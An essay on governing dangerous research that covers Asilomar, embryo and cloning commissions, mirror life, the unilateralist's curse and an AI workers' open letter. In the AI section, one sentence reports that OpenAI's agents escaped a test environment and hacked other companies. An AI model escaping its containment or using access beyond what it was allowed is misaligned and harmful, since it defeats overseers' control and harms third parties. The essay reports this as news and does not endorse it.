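The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Peterson counts 153 participants: 83 molecular biologists from the United States, 50 from other countries, 16 journalists and 4 lawyers. Berg and the other organisers drew up the list from their own recommendations. They invited Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard microbiologist who belonged to the radical group Science for the People, but he could not come. When he suggested a junior researcher from the same group, they declined, saying they wanted senior scientists, not representatives of organisations. The journalists had to stay for the whole conference and could not send anything to their editors until it was over.

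The participants quarrelled at first because some feared that calling any experiment hazardous would make the moratorium permanent, while others feared that governments would ban the research if scientists seemed careless. Berg later recalled that the mood changed when someone proposed estimating the risk of each type of experiment and setting precautions to match, which gave the participants an alternative to allowing or forbidding everything.

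Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels of containment, each adding to the one before:

- **Minimal risk:** staff wear laboratory coats and do not eat, drink or smoke at work.
- **Low risk:** only laboratory staff may enter, and they use safety cabinets for anything likely to put droplets in the air.
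- **Moderate risk:** the air pressure is kept below that outside, so that air leaks in and not out, and the bacteria must be weakened strains that multiply poorly elsewhere.
- **High risk:** the laboratory has airlocks, staff shower on leaving, and tests must have shown that the bacteria can be confined to the laboratory.

Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature counted as minimal risk. DNA from monkeys and apes required moderate containment, because it might contain hidden viruses that could infect people. Researchers were to defer some work, such as copying genes for toxins or DNA from highly dangerous microbes. The British biologist Sydney Brenner proposed using weakened bacteria, which made safety depend less on everyone following the rules, because a microbe that escaped would probably die.

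Berg and colleagues conceded that estimating the risks would be "difficult and intuitive at first". The levels were therefore based on the judgement of those present, who did not all agree. Andrew Lewis, a government virologist, wanted more data before any of the work went ahead. The four lawyers also seem to have influenced the outcome. One of them, Roger Dworkin, told the scientists that they could be liable for harm their experiments caused, which strengthened support for compulsory precautions.

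An NIH committee then turned the recommendations into guidelines. Its first draft was much weaker than the recommendations. After Berg and others protested and 48 biologists signed a joint letter, the committee tightened the rules. The final guidelines, issued in mid-1976, combined four levels of physical containment with three levels of biological containment. At the middle biological level, no more than about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory.

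The NIH could withhold money from scientists it funded, but it had no legal power to regulate research, so a private company that took no NIH money could ignore its guidelines. Officials later closed part of this gap by having the Food and Drug Administration refuse products whose makers had not followed the guidelines. Congress considered several bills but passed none, partly because scientists lobbied against them. Some cities passed their own rules, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, which acted after a review by a board of mostly ordinary residents.

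### Whether Asilomar succeeded

Berg and Singer, two of the organisers of the Asilomar conference, have argued that scientists' restrictions on their own recombinant DNA research worked. Their paper *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) reports that scientists had by then carried out millions of experiments with no documented harm to public health. The rules were strict at first and loosened as evidence came in, until most such experiments needed no regulation. Berg's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004) adds that the public trusted the scientists because they had raised the alarm about their own work, at some disadvantage to themselves and with reporters watching.

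The halt is good evidence that scientists can stop when they think they should, but weaker evidence that their rules would have contained a real danger. Berg and Singer say that the people who thought the research harmless turned out to be right. If so, almost any rules would have produced the same safety record. Scientists also gave up fairly little, since the halt covered only some experiments and most people expected it to be temporary.

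Critics have focused on the people and topics left out of the meeting. In his opening remarks, the biologist David Baltimore told participants that they would not discuss biological warfare or whether anyone should do this research at all. The organisers also left out the ethics of altering human genes. Berg and Singer say that this "was deliberate", because there was little time and such uses were speculative. That is a reasonable excuse for omitting gene therapy, which was years away, but it is less convincing for weapons, because the 1974 letter had described experiments that might make bacteria more toxic or harder to treat.

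Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." *CRISPR Democracy*, an essay by Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha in Issues in Science and Technology, develops this objection. They argue that scientists reduced a large public question to the risks they knew best, mainly laboratory accidents, and that everyone else then had to discuss it on those terms. The people who wrote the recommendations stood to gain most from lenient ones, and no one came from the developing world. In their view, the bitter fight over genetically modified crops reopened everything Asilomar had excluded, from the release of modified organisms to the ownership of seeds. Hurlbut has since written, in a passage republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, that this kind of self-regulation "has engendered reactive distrust".

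The criticism about who attended is sound. The claim that excluding the public caused distrust of genetically modified crops is harder to establish. Drugs made with the same techniques also followed from the conference, and Berg points out that countries which reject the crops accept the drugs. If exclusion had caused the distrust, people would probably distrust the drugs more too, though they may be more forgiving of a medicine they need than of a food. The essay is also a little unfair in saying that the difference between laboratory and industrial scale never came up, because the participants deferred certain experiments using more than ten litres of culture and warned of serious problems from large-scale use.

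The NIH later gave some members of the public a role. Its director, Donald Fredrickson, thought he had to consult people outside science, although some scientists strongly objected. He put two students, two ethicists, a judge and a consumer advocate on an advisory committee of twenty, and invited groups such as the Sierra Club to comment. A third of the seats on the main recombinant DNA committee later went to non-scientists. But by then the scientists had chosen the general approach.

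Historians and scientists still disagree about the 1975 Asilomar conference. According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, when some 300 people met in 2025 to mark its fiftieth anniversary, the historian who led the planning described three rival accounts of it: a model of responsibility, a needless disruption of good research, and an exercise in elitism. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that the field was tiny in 1975, so researchers could keep things more or less under control. The tools are now cheap and widespread, and he no longer thinks researchers alone should have a say.

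### Heritable genome editing

In March 2015, Baltimore and Berg joined a group proposing another worldwide moratorium, this time on changes to human genes that children would inherit. A new technique called CRISPR had made it much easier to alter DNA at a chosen place. That December, the American, British and Chinese scientific academies held an international summit in Washington to discuss editing human genes.

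In 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist who had trained in the United States, announced the birth of two girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Other scientists were horrified, but they could not undo what he had done and had no authority over him. A Chinese court eventually sent him to prison.

The calls for restraint may have deterred some researchers, though nobody can count how many. But the case shows how much Asilomar had depended on its circumstances. Few laboratories could work with recombinant DNA in 1974, and many of them relied on the same funder. By 2018 far more people could edit an embryo, in countries with different rules, and the first to do it could expect to become famous.

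The disagreement also went beyond safety. Asilomar's participants mostly wanted the research to continue and argued over how to do it safely, but people who object to altering future generations may still object if the method is safe. Berg himself expected an Asilomar-style conference on such disputes to end in "acrimony and policy stagnation" and thought that compromise might have to come through politics and majority rule. After He's announcement, the scientific academies nonetheless turned to an expert commission. In *Democratic Governance of Human Germline Genome Editing*, Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha (2019) called this premature because a single commission would set the agenda for countries that regulate science in very different ways.

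### Mirror bacteria

Like gloves, the molecules of life can be left- or right-handed. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of molecules with the opposite handedness to those in every known organism. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against a mirror bacterium.

In December 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid et al., 2024) warned of these dangers in *Science*. Some of the scientists who wrote it had helped lead the attempt to make mirror cells. According to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, they included recipients of a three-million-dollar grant that the US National Science Foundation had awarded for this purpose in 2019. Kate Adamala had worked towards mirror cells but gave it up. According to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could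 Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the group recommended that nobody do research aimed at creating mirror bacteria unless evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

The mirror-life group sets a heavier burden of proof than Berg's committee did in 1974. The committee asked for a pause until the hazards had been evaluated, whereas the mirror-life group wants the work to stay stopped until there is evidence of safety. The group also spoke up much earlier in the technology's development. JCVI's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from "mirror bacteria"* (2024) put the capability at least a decade away, so few careers or companies depended on it. The group included researchers from immunology, ecology and plant science as well as synthetic biology, and it asked for a discussion that would include policymakers and society at large.

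Mirror life came up again at the Asilomar anniversary meeting in February 2025. An article in Think Global Health describes a later statement, signed by funders and policymakers as well as researchers, that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. The funders' signatures are useful because a laboratory is unlikely to spend ten years on a project without funding. But the article's writers, who had helped to organise the statement, also wrote that "scientific self-restraint is not enough" and that governments need lasting policies. They could not see how anyone would stop a determined person from making mirror bacteria once it became feasible. On the 2024 estimate, that capability was still years away in 2026, so the agreement had not yet been tested by anyone able to break it.

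### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies building the most advanced models, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

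In an open letter, employees of major AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning the use of AI systems to build better ones (CNN, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). CNN's headline makes this sound like a demand to slow down at once. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports it more carefully as a request for help building the means to slow down if that ever becomes necessary. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a supportive statement from OpenAI, which also put the need for a slower pace "at some point in the future".

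A week before the letter, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. OpenAI paused some of its own training, but such pauses are hard to sustain because AI companies face what Axios calls a prisoner's dilemma (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Everyone would be better off if all the companies showed restraint, but each company does better individually if it doesn't. A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals without removing the danger they pose.

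The biologists of 1974 stopped their own experiments before asking others to do the same. The AI employees turned to a government, which suggests that they did not expect voluntary restraint to be enough. Their warning is worth taking seriously because they know the systems. But they also earn their living from those systems, and a limit on the pace of development could protect companies that are already ahead. People outside the industry therefore have good reason to examine any limit it helps to design.

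### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose that 20 groups are able to carry out a dangerous experiment, and that each has an independent 5 per cent chance of going ahead. The chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36 per cent. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.64

or about 64 per cent. With five groups it would be about 23 per cent, and with a hundred it would be over 99 per cent. To bring the risk from 20 groups down to 5 per cent, each group would need to have only about one chance in 400 of going ahead. Few professions could promise that every member is so reliable.

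One might hope to solve this by training scientists to be more conscientious. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that good intentions are not enough. In their model, everyone wants to act only if the result would be good for the world, but each person's estimate of its value contains a random error. If the action is really harmful and each of N people has a probability p of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that somebody goes ahead is

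P = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

When the harm is as large as a typical error in estimating it, each person has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead, and with four people the chance that at least one does so is about 50 per cent. Whoever makes the most optimistic error decides the outcome. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to an auction, where the winner may well have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

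The 64 per cent figure depends on the groups deciding independently. Scientists read the same journals and influence one another, so their mistakes tend to coincide. If all 20 groups always reached the same decision, the risk would be only 5 per cent. Discussion therefore lowers the risk. But the person most likely to go ahead may be someone who avoids the discussion, and people who want fame or profit have a further reason to be optimistic.

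Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" for people who could each act alone. They can share their evidence, or demand a larger expected benefit before acting alone. If they still disagree, they can keep their own opinions but let the group decide, for example by majority vote. The paper gives the 1974 moratorium as an example of scientists creating a procedure for deciding together. Someone who rejects the principle is not bound by it. Funders can reduce the number of groups able to act, and journals can screen papers for dangerous details, though editors and governments later argued over how to do this for research on the H5N1 bird flu virus. Laws can also restrict people who need neither a grant nor a publication.

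A rule against acting alone has drawbacks. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, when most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues admit that many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries, but suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures. A reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, takes these advances as evidence against the rule. A stronger argument for the rule, at least for pathogens, is that a bad decision can do far more damage than a delay. If a group wrongly holds back a useful experiment, patients may die in the meantime, but someone can still do it later, whereas no one can remove a mirror bacterium that has spread through the soil. Acting alone can also prevent restriction, because a single country that misjudges the danger can block a treaty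 that needs everyone's agreement.

Scientists understand the work better than legislators and can act sooner. In 1974 they had a halt in place before Congress had passed anything. Their speed is most valuable while few people can do harm. Once many people can, enforcement matters more than expertise, and a profession has little power over people who do not care about its approval.

A vote among scientists also leaves open who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if only those able to carry out an experiment can vote, the result will lean towards going ahead, because some of the people who thought it a bad idea never acquired the ability. Adamala could eventually lose her vote under this rule because she abandoned her work on mirror cells. Bostrom and colleagues also imagine a case where three people are able to act and two of them are in favour, while almost all of the millions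 of others who would be affected are against it.

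## Philosophers and ethics commissions

Governments sometimes seek advice from outside science by appointing an ethics commission to consider the moral questions a technology raises. Philosophers often sit on these commissions and occasionally chair them. They are unelected and cannot estimate how likely a virus is to escape, so it is fair to ask what they contribute.

### What philosophical training adds

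Suppose an experiment has one chance in a million of killing everyone on Earth, and nobody has asked the rest of the world for permission. A defender might argue as follows:

1. Most people run a bigger risk than this of dying on the roads in any one year, partly because of drivers who never asked their permission.
2. Those drivers do nothing wrong by driving carefully.
3. Therefore the experimenters do nothing wrong either.

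A philosopher would first want to know what the two sides disagree about. An opponent may doubt the estimate of one in a million, think that risk too high, or object to any such gamble. It helps to ask whether the opponent would give way if the risk proved to be a thousand times smaller. More physics might settle the matter, but only if the answer is yes.

The argument also tacitly assumes that only the size of the risk to each person matters, which a hypothetical case can test. A man points a gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger for fun. The gun has a million chambers, and only one is loaded. The stranger faces less risk than he does from a year's traffic, but almost everyone would say that the man has wronged him. The reason for imposing a risk therefore matters too.

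The premise also implies that an experiment that kills about 8,000 people at random is equivalent to one with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion, because each person's risk is the same. Anyone who shares the dislike of large gambles that Kent described must therefore reject the premise.

The opposite principle, that nobody may impose any risk of death without consent, is no better, because it would forbid driving, flying over houses and lighting a stove in a block of flats. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a middle position, that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Careful driving can pass this test, because most people whom traffic endangers also gain from having roads. The man with the gun fails it. The experiment passes only if its benefits reach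 the people at risk, so its defender has to explain who gains as well as show that the risk is small, and has yet to do so. Hansson's test does not settle whether to go ahead, because it leaves open who judges what is to a person's advantage.

### Whether philosophers are moral experts

Many British philosophers of the mid-twentieth century thought that their profession knew no more about right and wrong than anyone else. Peter Singer disagreed in a 1972 article, "Moral Experts". He argued that deciding what one ought to do can be hard, because one has to gather facts, pick out those that matter, combine them with a moral view and guard against favouring oneself. Philosophers have practice in spotting bad inferences, understand moral concepts and can think about such questions full time. Singer concluded that they should reach sound moral conclusions more often than most people.

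The best reply to Singer is that skill in argument does not guarantee good premises, so a clever person can construct a valid defence of something terrible. The skill may also protect philosophers from mistakes less than he hoped. In 2012 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman reported that the order of moral dilemmas swayed professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. Singer could answer that the study tested quick verdicts on puzzles, while a commission has months to catch its mistakes.

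David Archard argued against deferring to philosophers on moral questions in "Why Moral Philosophers Are Not and Should Not Be Moral Experts" (2011). He argued that moral theories rest on common-sense morality, the basic precepts that ordinary people already know and live by, so philosophers have no separate source of moral knowledge. He allowed that philosophers may be better at developing those precepts into a full set of judgements, but he thought others still should not defer to them, because individuals should run their own lives and citizens should make their laws democratically. Archard still saw a place for philosophers in public decisions, and he later chaired the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body that studies ethical questions in biology and medicine.

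One reply to Archard is that people who start from the same beliefs are not all equally good at reasoning from them. Every native speaker knows English grammar, but a linguist can point out a rule that the speaker has followed for years without noticing. Similarly, the case of the man with the gun relies only on what most people already believe, yet the argument about roads can sound convincing until somebody mentions that case. This reply answers Archard's point about knowledge better than his point about democracy, because a philosopher may be more likely than others to judge a risk correctly and still have no right to impose it on them.

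Philosophers also disagree with one another. Utilitarians judge an action by its consequences, while followers of Kant hold that some ways of treating people are wrong even when the results are good. A government that wanted to obey the philosophers would have to choose which ones. Archard did not think this disagreement disproves moral expertise, and scientists disagree too. But scientists can often find out who is right by experiment, and nobody can test utilitarianism that way. Disagreement is less of a problem if philosophers only have to clarify the question, since two of them can reach opposite conclusions and still agree on which point they dispute.

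### The Warnock Committee

In July 1982, four years after the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the British government appointed a committee to recommend rules for IVF and research on human embryos. The philosopher Mary Warnock chaired it. The other fifteen members included six doctors, three people who worked in the law, two social workers, a theologian and one research embryologist, Anne McLaren. They heard from well over a hundred organisations, among them churches and rabbis, and received 695 letters and submissions from the public. Their conclusions appeared in the Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984).

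In BioNews' *Baroness Mary Warnock interview on the 14-day rule*, Warnock said that philosophers make useful committee chairs because they have no subject matter of their own and are used to clarifying what people mean. She also thought that opponents of embryo research would not have trusted a doctor or a scientist as chair. The committee depended on McLaren and on Jeremy Metters, a civil servant with a scientific background, for the biology. One member later wrote for the Progress Educational Trust, a fertility and genetics charity, "We could not have produced our report without these two people."

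Much of the public argument was about when life begins. The committee called the possible answers "complex amalgams of factual and moral judgements" and instead asked how it is right to treat an embryo. It also declined to decide by adding up benefits and harms, because people might find an activity unacceptable whatever its benefits. A majority concluded that an embryo should have some legal protection, though less than a child or an adult, and that researchers should be allowed to use embryos under licence for a limited time.

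Biology alone could not supply the limit. Development is continuous, and the committee found no single stage after which an embryo should not be kept alive. It wanted an exact limit anyway, to calm public anxiety. Witnesses had suggested several:

| Limit after fertilisation | Reason | Who favoured it |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 days | The embryo begins to implant in the womb | Some of the groups giving evidence |
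| About 11 to 13 days | Implantation ends | Medical Research Council, Royal College of Physicians |
| 14 days | | British Medical Association |
| 17 days | Early neural development begins | Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists |
| 22 to 23 days, less a margin for safety | The neural tube, which becomes the spinal cord, begins to close | Some of those who thought that only the embryo's capacity for pain mattered |

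Franklin (2019), in *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, used newly opened government files to reconstruct the meeting of 9 November 1983, which the Warnock committee spent entirely on embryo research. The committee based its limit on the primitive streak, a heap of cells that forms at one end of the embryo around day 15. An embryo can still split into identical twins until about then, and the committee took the streak to mark the beginning of individual development. The 14-day limit falls just before the streak forms and just after implantation ends, so it also suited those who had wanted research to stop at the end of implantation.

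The choice of the streak rests on a moral argument as well as a biological one. If an embryo may still become two people, it is hard to argue that it is already one particular person. A critic can reply that an embryo may be worth protecting even while it can still divide. Franklin observes that the biological evidence was well established, but that different evidence could have supported a different law.

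Seven of the sixteen members dissented on embryo research. Three of them, a neurologist and two social workers, opposed all experiments on embryos. They agreed with their colleagues that the beginning of a person is "not a question of fact but of decision", but they thought it wrong to create something with the potential to become a person and then destroy it. They also rejected the claim that infertility treatment could not improve without such research. They pointed out that early heart transplants had all failed, but surgeons had attempted each one in the hope that the patient would live.

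The other four, who included the theologian and a general practitioner, accepted research on "spare" embryos left over from fertility treatment but not the creation of embryos for research. They relied partly on the doctrine of double effect, which holds that something wrong to choose for its own sake may be justified as a by-product of a well-intentioned act. The majority answered that neither kind of embryo would ever reach a womb, so its origin made no difference. The committee supported research on spare embryos by thirteen to three, but creating embryos for research by only nine to seven. Doctors were on both sides, unlike at the Grace Cathedral forum, where the panel split by profession.

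Parliament took six more years to pass the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*. Under the Act, nobody may create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence, and no licence can authorise keeping one after the primitive streak appears. The Act treats the streak as having appeared by the end of day 14 at the latest, not counting time in storage.

### A line that is partly arbitrary

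Nothing happens on day 14 that makes an embryo more valuable. Warnock accepted that the exact number was a choice, but BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her denying that the committee "drew it out of a hat". She defended the number mainly on practical grounds, telling BioNews that "Everybody can count up to 14, and everybody can keep a record." She thought that a limit describing only a stage of development would not have worked, and that Parliament would not have passed the proposals without a definite number of days.

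This is a good defence. Speed limits and voting ages are arbitrary in the same way, and a society that waited to find the perfect line would have no rule. Breaking the 14-day limit is a crime, so people should be able to tell in advance whether they are about to commit one. But the ease of counting days explains only why the limit should be a number. The reasons for choosing 14 over 6 or 22 are moral, and people still disagree about them.

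The limit was also easy to keep because, until 2016, scientists had no prospect of sustaining embryos beyond it, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics. Once they did, pressure to change the limit grew. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the regulator that the 1990 Act set up, has asked the government to extend it. BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports that the HFEA's chief executive announced this at a conference in 2024. The HFEA hopes that research on the third and fourth weeks, about which little is known, would help explain miscarriage and genetic conditions.

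The Nuffield Council on Bioethics has been reviewing the 14-day rule since early 2025 and has consulted members of the public. It first planned to publish its final report in mid-2026, but by April it was planning an autumn launch, according to its *14-Day Rule Public Dialogue Oversight Group Minutes* (2026). Its web page *Public dialogue*, updated in early December 2026, still presented a change to the rule as an open question.

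The Netherlands has changed its law in a different respect. On 10 November 2026 the Dutch Senate voted by 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos for research, as Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026) reports. The Warnock Committee had split nine to seven on the same question four decades earlier, and the close Dutch vote suggests that agreement has not grown much since. The Dutch kept the 14-day limit, although *Human embryo research*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, notes that their Health Council had recommended 28 days.

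The three members of the Warnock committee who opposed all embryo research predicted in 1984 that any limit on its duration would come under pressure. The British 14-day limit has nonetheless lasted more than thirty years, and open review by Parliament does not mean that it has simply eroded. Whether to extend it depends on what people think it was for. If it was a compromise between people who disagreed, better science is a reason to renegotiate it, but the people who gave something up in the first bargain should take part in the next. If it marked a real change in what is owed to an embryo, new techniques are no reason to move it. A 28-day limit would also allow research past the point when the neural tube begins to close, which was among the latest limits anyone proposed to the committee in 1984. Warnock herself opposed extending the limit.

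### The President's Council on Bioethics

In 2001 President George W. Bush created the President's Council on Bioethics and chose Leon Kass to lead it. Kass had trained in medicine and biochemistry before turning to ethics. Bush ordered the council to set out competing moral positions fully and not to make consensus its main concern, whereas Warnock's committee had limited itself to proposals that a government could carry out.

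Kass was already a well-known opponent of human cloning. His 1997 essay "The Wisdom of Repugnance" had argued that disgust can express a wisdom that people cannot fully put into words. Warnock's committee also took feelings seriously and thought that moral conclusions could not be separated from them, but it did not consider its members' own feelings a credible basis for recommendations. Its approach is safer for a public body, because an opponent can examine an argument but can do little to assess a report of disgust. Kass would reply that people can see some wrongs more clearly than they can argue against them.

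In its 2002 report, *Human Cloning and Human Dignity*, the council unanimously opposed cloning to produce children. On cloning embryos for research, ten members recommended a four-year moratorium and seven wanted the work to proceed under regulation. In 2004 the White House did not reappoint two of those seven, the cell biologist Elizabeth Blackburn and the ethicist William May. Blackburn accused the administration of distorting science for political ends. Kass denied that politics had influenced the council's membership.

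Whoever appoints a commission can decide a close vote by choosing its members. Critics went too far in concluding that the appointer chooses the commission's answer, since seven of Bush's appointees voted against the moratorium. But if two of the ten who voted for it had been replaced by people who thought like the seven, it would have lost by nine votes to eight. Two such replacements in the majority of the Warnock Committee, which British ministers had chosen, would also have reversed its nine-to-seven vote on creating embryos.

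A close vote by a commission is therefore poor evidence of what is right, or of what the public thinks. Its arguments are more useful, provided it also publishes the dissents, because readers can judge them without knowing who appointed the members. Both bodies published their dissents and left the decision to others. Parliament adopted much of what the British committee proposed, while Congress enacted neither the moratorium nor a ban on cloning to produce children.

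### Philosophers at AI companies

Some of the companies that build the most capable AI systems now employ philosophers. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, writes on her website that her team trains models to be more honest and to have good character traits. Anthropic credits her as the main author of the "constitution" it published in January 2026, which describes the values and behaviour it wants its Claude models to have. Another philosopher, Joe Carlsmith, wrote parts of it. At Google DeepMind, Iason Gabriel has written about how to choose principles for AI systems when people hold different values, and in 2024 he led a long study of the ethics of AI assistants.

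This work influences how a system behaves once a company has decided to build it. Philosophers at these companies have no evident power, as philosophers, to stop the building. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the companies' own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, senior executives make the decisions, with some oversight by the board. When Carlsmith joined Anthropic in 2025, he published an essay in which he put the probability that technology of this kind would destroy humanity's future in double digits and explained why he still thought it right to work there. He hoped to make the technology safer from inside the company.

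A philosopher employed by a company can act much faster than a commission. Askell's team can change how a model behaves before the public ever uses it, whereas the Act came eight years after Warnock's committee was appointed. But seven members of that committee could record their disagreement in an official publication, and an employee has no such right. Employees can argue, refuse a task or resign. A philosopher who thought the company should stop would have to convince executives whose business depends on continuing.

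## Religious thinkers and institutions

The theologian on the Warnock Committee had one of its sixteen votes. Most religious leaders who want to influence a decision about technology work from outside such committees, where they may offer moral ideas, represent believers or press a government to act. Someone can do one of these well and another badly. A theologian with a sound argument may have no followers, and a petition can move a government to act on a danger that its signatories have misunderstood.

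### The 1980 letter and *Splicing Life*

In June 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled that inventors could patent living organisms, in a case about bacteria engineered to break down oil. A few days later the general secretaries of the United States Catholic Conference, the Synagogue Council of America and the National Council of Churches wrote to President Jimmy Carter. They warned of "a new era of fundamental danger" and of "those who would play God". They complained that no government body was adequately controlling genetic engineering or addressing its ethics, and asked for a way for people from across society to advise the government.

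The President's Commission for the Study of Ethical Problems in Medicine took up the request, though the subject lay outside its mandate, and replied in *Splicing Life* (1982). According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Gene splicing*, Carter created the commission in response to the letter, but its members were already meeting in May 1980.

The religious leaders got much of what they wanted on procedure. The commission agreed that their complaint about oversight was well founded. It found that at least 15 federal agencies were or could be involved in genetic engineering, but none was responsible for the whole field. The NIH's recombinant DNA committee had concentrated on laboratory accidents. The commission wanted oversight to cover the technique's intended uses as well, and wanted the overseers to be independent of the NIH to avoid a conflict of interest. It suggested, among other options,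 a new body of 11 to 15 people, possibly with a majority of non-scientists. The government did not create that body, but the NIH committee began to review proposals for gene therapy in patients. The letter therefore helped revive a subject that the organisers of Asilomar had deliberately left out.

The three religious organisations got less of what they wanted on the substance. The commission found no reason to think that any current or planned genetic engineering was wrong in itself, and it did not see the "fundamental danger" described in the letter. At the commission's request, the organisations had appointed scholars to explain the theology behind the letter, and these scholars contributed to this result. None of them argued that gene splicing as such went against God's purposes. They described human beings as in some sense co-creators with God, with a duty to use their powers for human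 benefit. The commission did recommend especially close scrutiny of genetic changes that children would inherit, but secular critics had also raised that concern, so the recommendation cannot be credited to the letter alone.

In June 1983 about 75 people, most of them religious leaders, signed a resolution against engineering human genes. According to the Washington Post's *Clergymen Ask Ban on Efforts To Alter Genes* (1983), they wanted to prohibit it even for curing genetic diseases, arguing that no individual or group could claim the right to make such decisions for future generations. But a ban is also a decision for future generations, including people who will inherit a disease that someone could have removed.

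Other believers opposed restriction. Christianity Today's *Should Christians Oppose Genetic Engineering?* quotes Lewis Bird, who helped lead the Christian Medical Society's ethics commission, warning against "unwarranted futuristic scenarios" that unfairly held back the technology. Bird thought God had made people stewards of creation and that this stewardship included reshaping living organisms.

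### The cloning testimony of 1997

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. President Bill Clinton gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission 90 days to advise him on human cloning. The NIH Catalyst (1997) reported that the people the commission hastily gathered to help included Catholic, Protestant, Jewish and Muslim scholars. The commission's report, *Cloning Human Beings* (1997), has a chapter on their arguments, *Religious Perspectives*.

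The commission heard from religious thinkers partly because religious traditions guide many citizens' responses, and a policy that provokes widespread and lasting moral objection may not work. It also wanted to know how far the religious arguments rested on premises that people outside each tradition could accept.

The witnesses disagreed, often with members of their own faith. Albert Moraczewski, a Catholic priest, testified that cloning a person was always wrong, however good the purpose. The Lutheran Gilbert Meilaender also opposed it, because he thought a cloned child would be a designed product rather than a welcomed gift. Another Protestant, Nancy Duff, doubted that cloning would undermine the family. She did not think infertility was serious enough to justify it, but she could accept cloning a patient with a fatal disease to obtain compatible bone marrow, provided the parents raised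 the cloned child like any other.

Rabbi Elliot Dorff wanted the government to regulate cloning rather than ban it, since Jewish tradition demands that people do their best to heal. Rabbi Moshe Tendler imagined a sterile man whose whole family had died in the Holocaust and said, "I would certainly clone him." The Muslim scholar Abdulaziz Sachedina thought Islam could accept some therapeutic uses of cloning if the child's lineage remained clear. The Shi'ite jurist Sheikh Fadlallah said cloning had been discovered "because God allowed it". The commission took his remark from a news report whose headline was about a Saudi cleric's view that cloning should be punishable by death or amputation.

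The commission advised Congress to ban the cloning of children for three to five years and then reconsider. It relied mainly on the physical danger to the child, which concerned both religious and secular people. The religious testimony therefore influenced the commission's arguments more than its recommendation. Because the commission had found no single religious view, it could hardly use religion as the basis for a permanent ban. Some witnesses thought cloning was always wrong, but the commission recommended only a temporary ban, and Congress did not pass it.

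The disagreement later narrowed. Lawrence Journal-World's *Major religions denounce cloning* quotes a National Council of Churches official who knew of no faith that advocated cloning people except the Raelians, a small movement that believes aliens created humanity. Religions remained divided over cloning embryos for medical research.

These divisions make it hard for a government to learn what believers want by asking their leaders. Even where a church has one official teaching, its members may not follow it. Surveys have long found, for example, that most American Catholics reject their church's teaching on contraception. Religious leaders can explain to a commission what their tradition teaches and why, but a government has to ask believers directly to find out what they think.

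### Public reason and translation

In *Political Liberalism* (1993) and a later essay, the American philosopher John Rawls argued that citizens should settle fundamental political questions by "public reason", which means giving reasons that people of different faiths and philosophies can reasonably be expected to accept. By this standard, it would be wrong for a parliament to ban a technology because it offends God, since citizens who do not believe in God would have to obey the law without having any reason to accept its justification.

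Rawls left churches free to speak. His requirement to give public reasons applies mainly to judges, officials, candidates and people deciding how to vote, and even they may use religious arguments if they also give sufficient public reasons in due course. The requirement also rules out relying only on secular philosophies that many citizens reject, so a legislator could not defend a ban just by saying that utilitarianism requires it. Limits on a technology may not always be fundamental enough for the requirement to apply.

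The National Council of Churches (1986) wanted Christians' opinions on genetic engineering to draw on scientific data, theology, ethical sensitivity and faith in "God's revealed purposes". Under Rawls's rule, a legislator could justify a law by the data and perhaps by the ethics, but not by God's revealed purposes.

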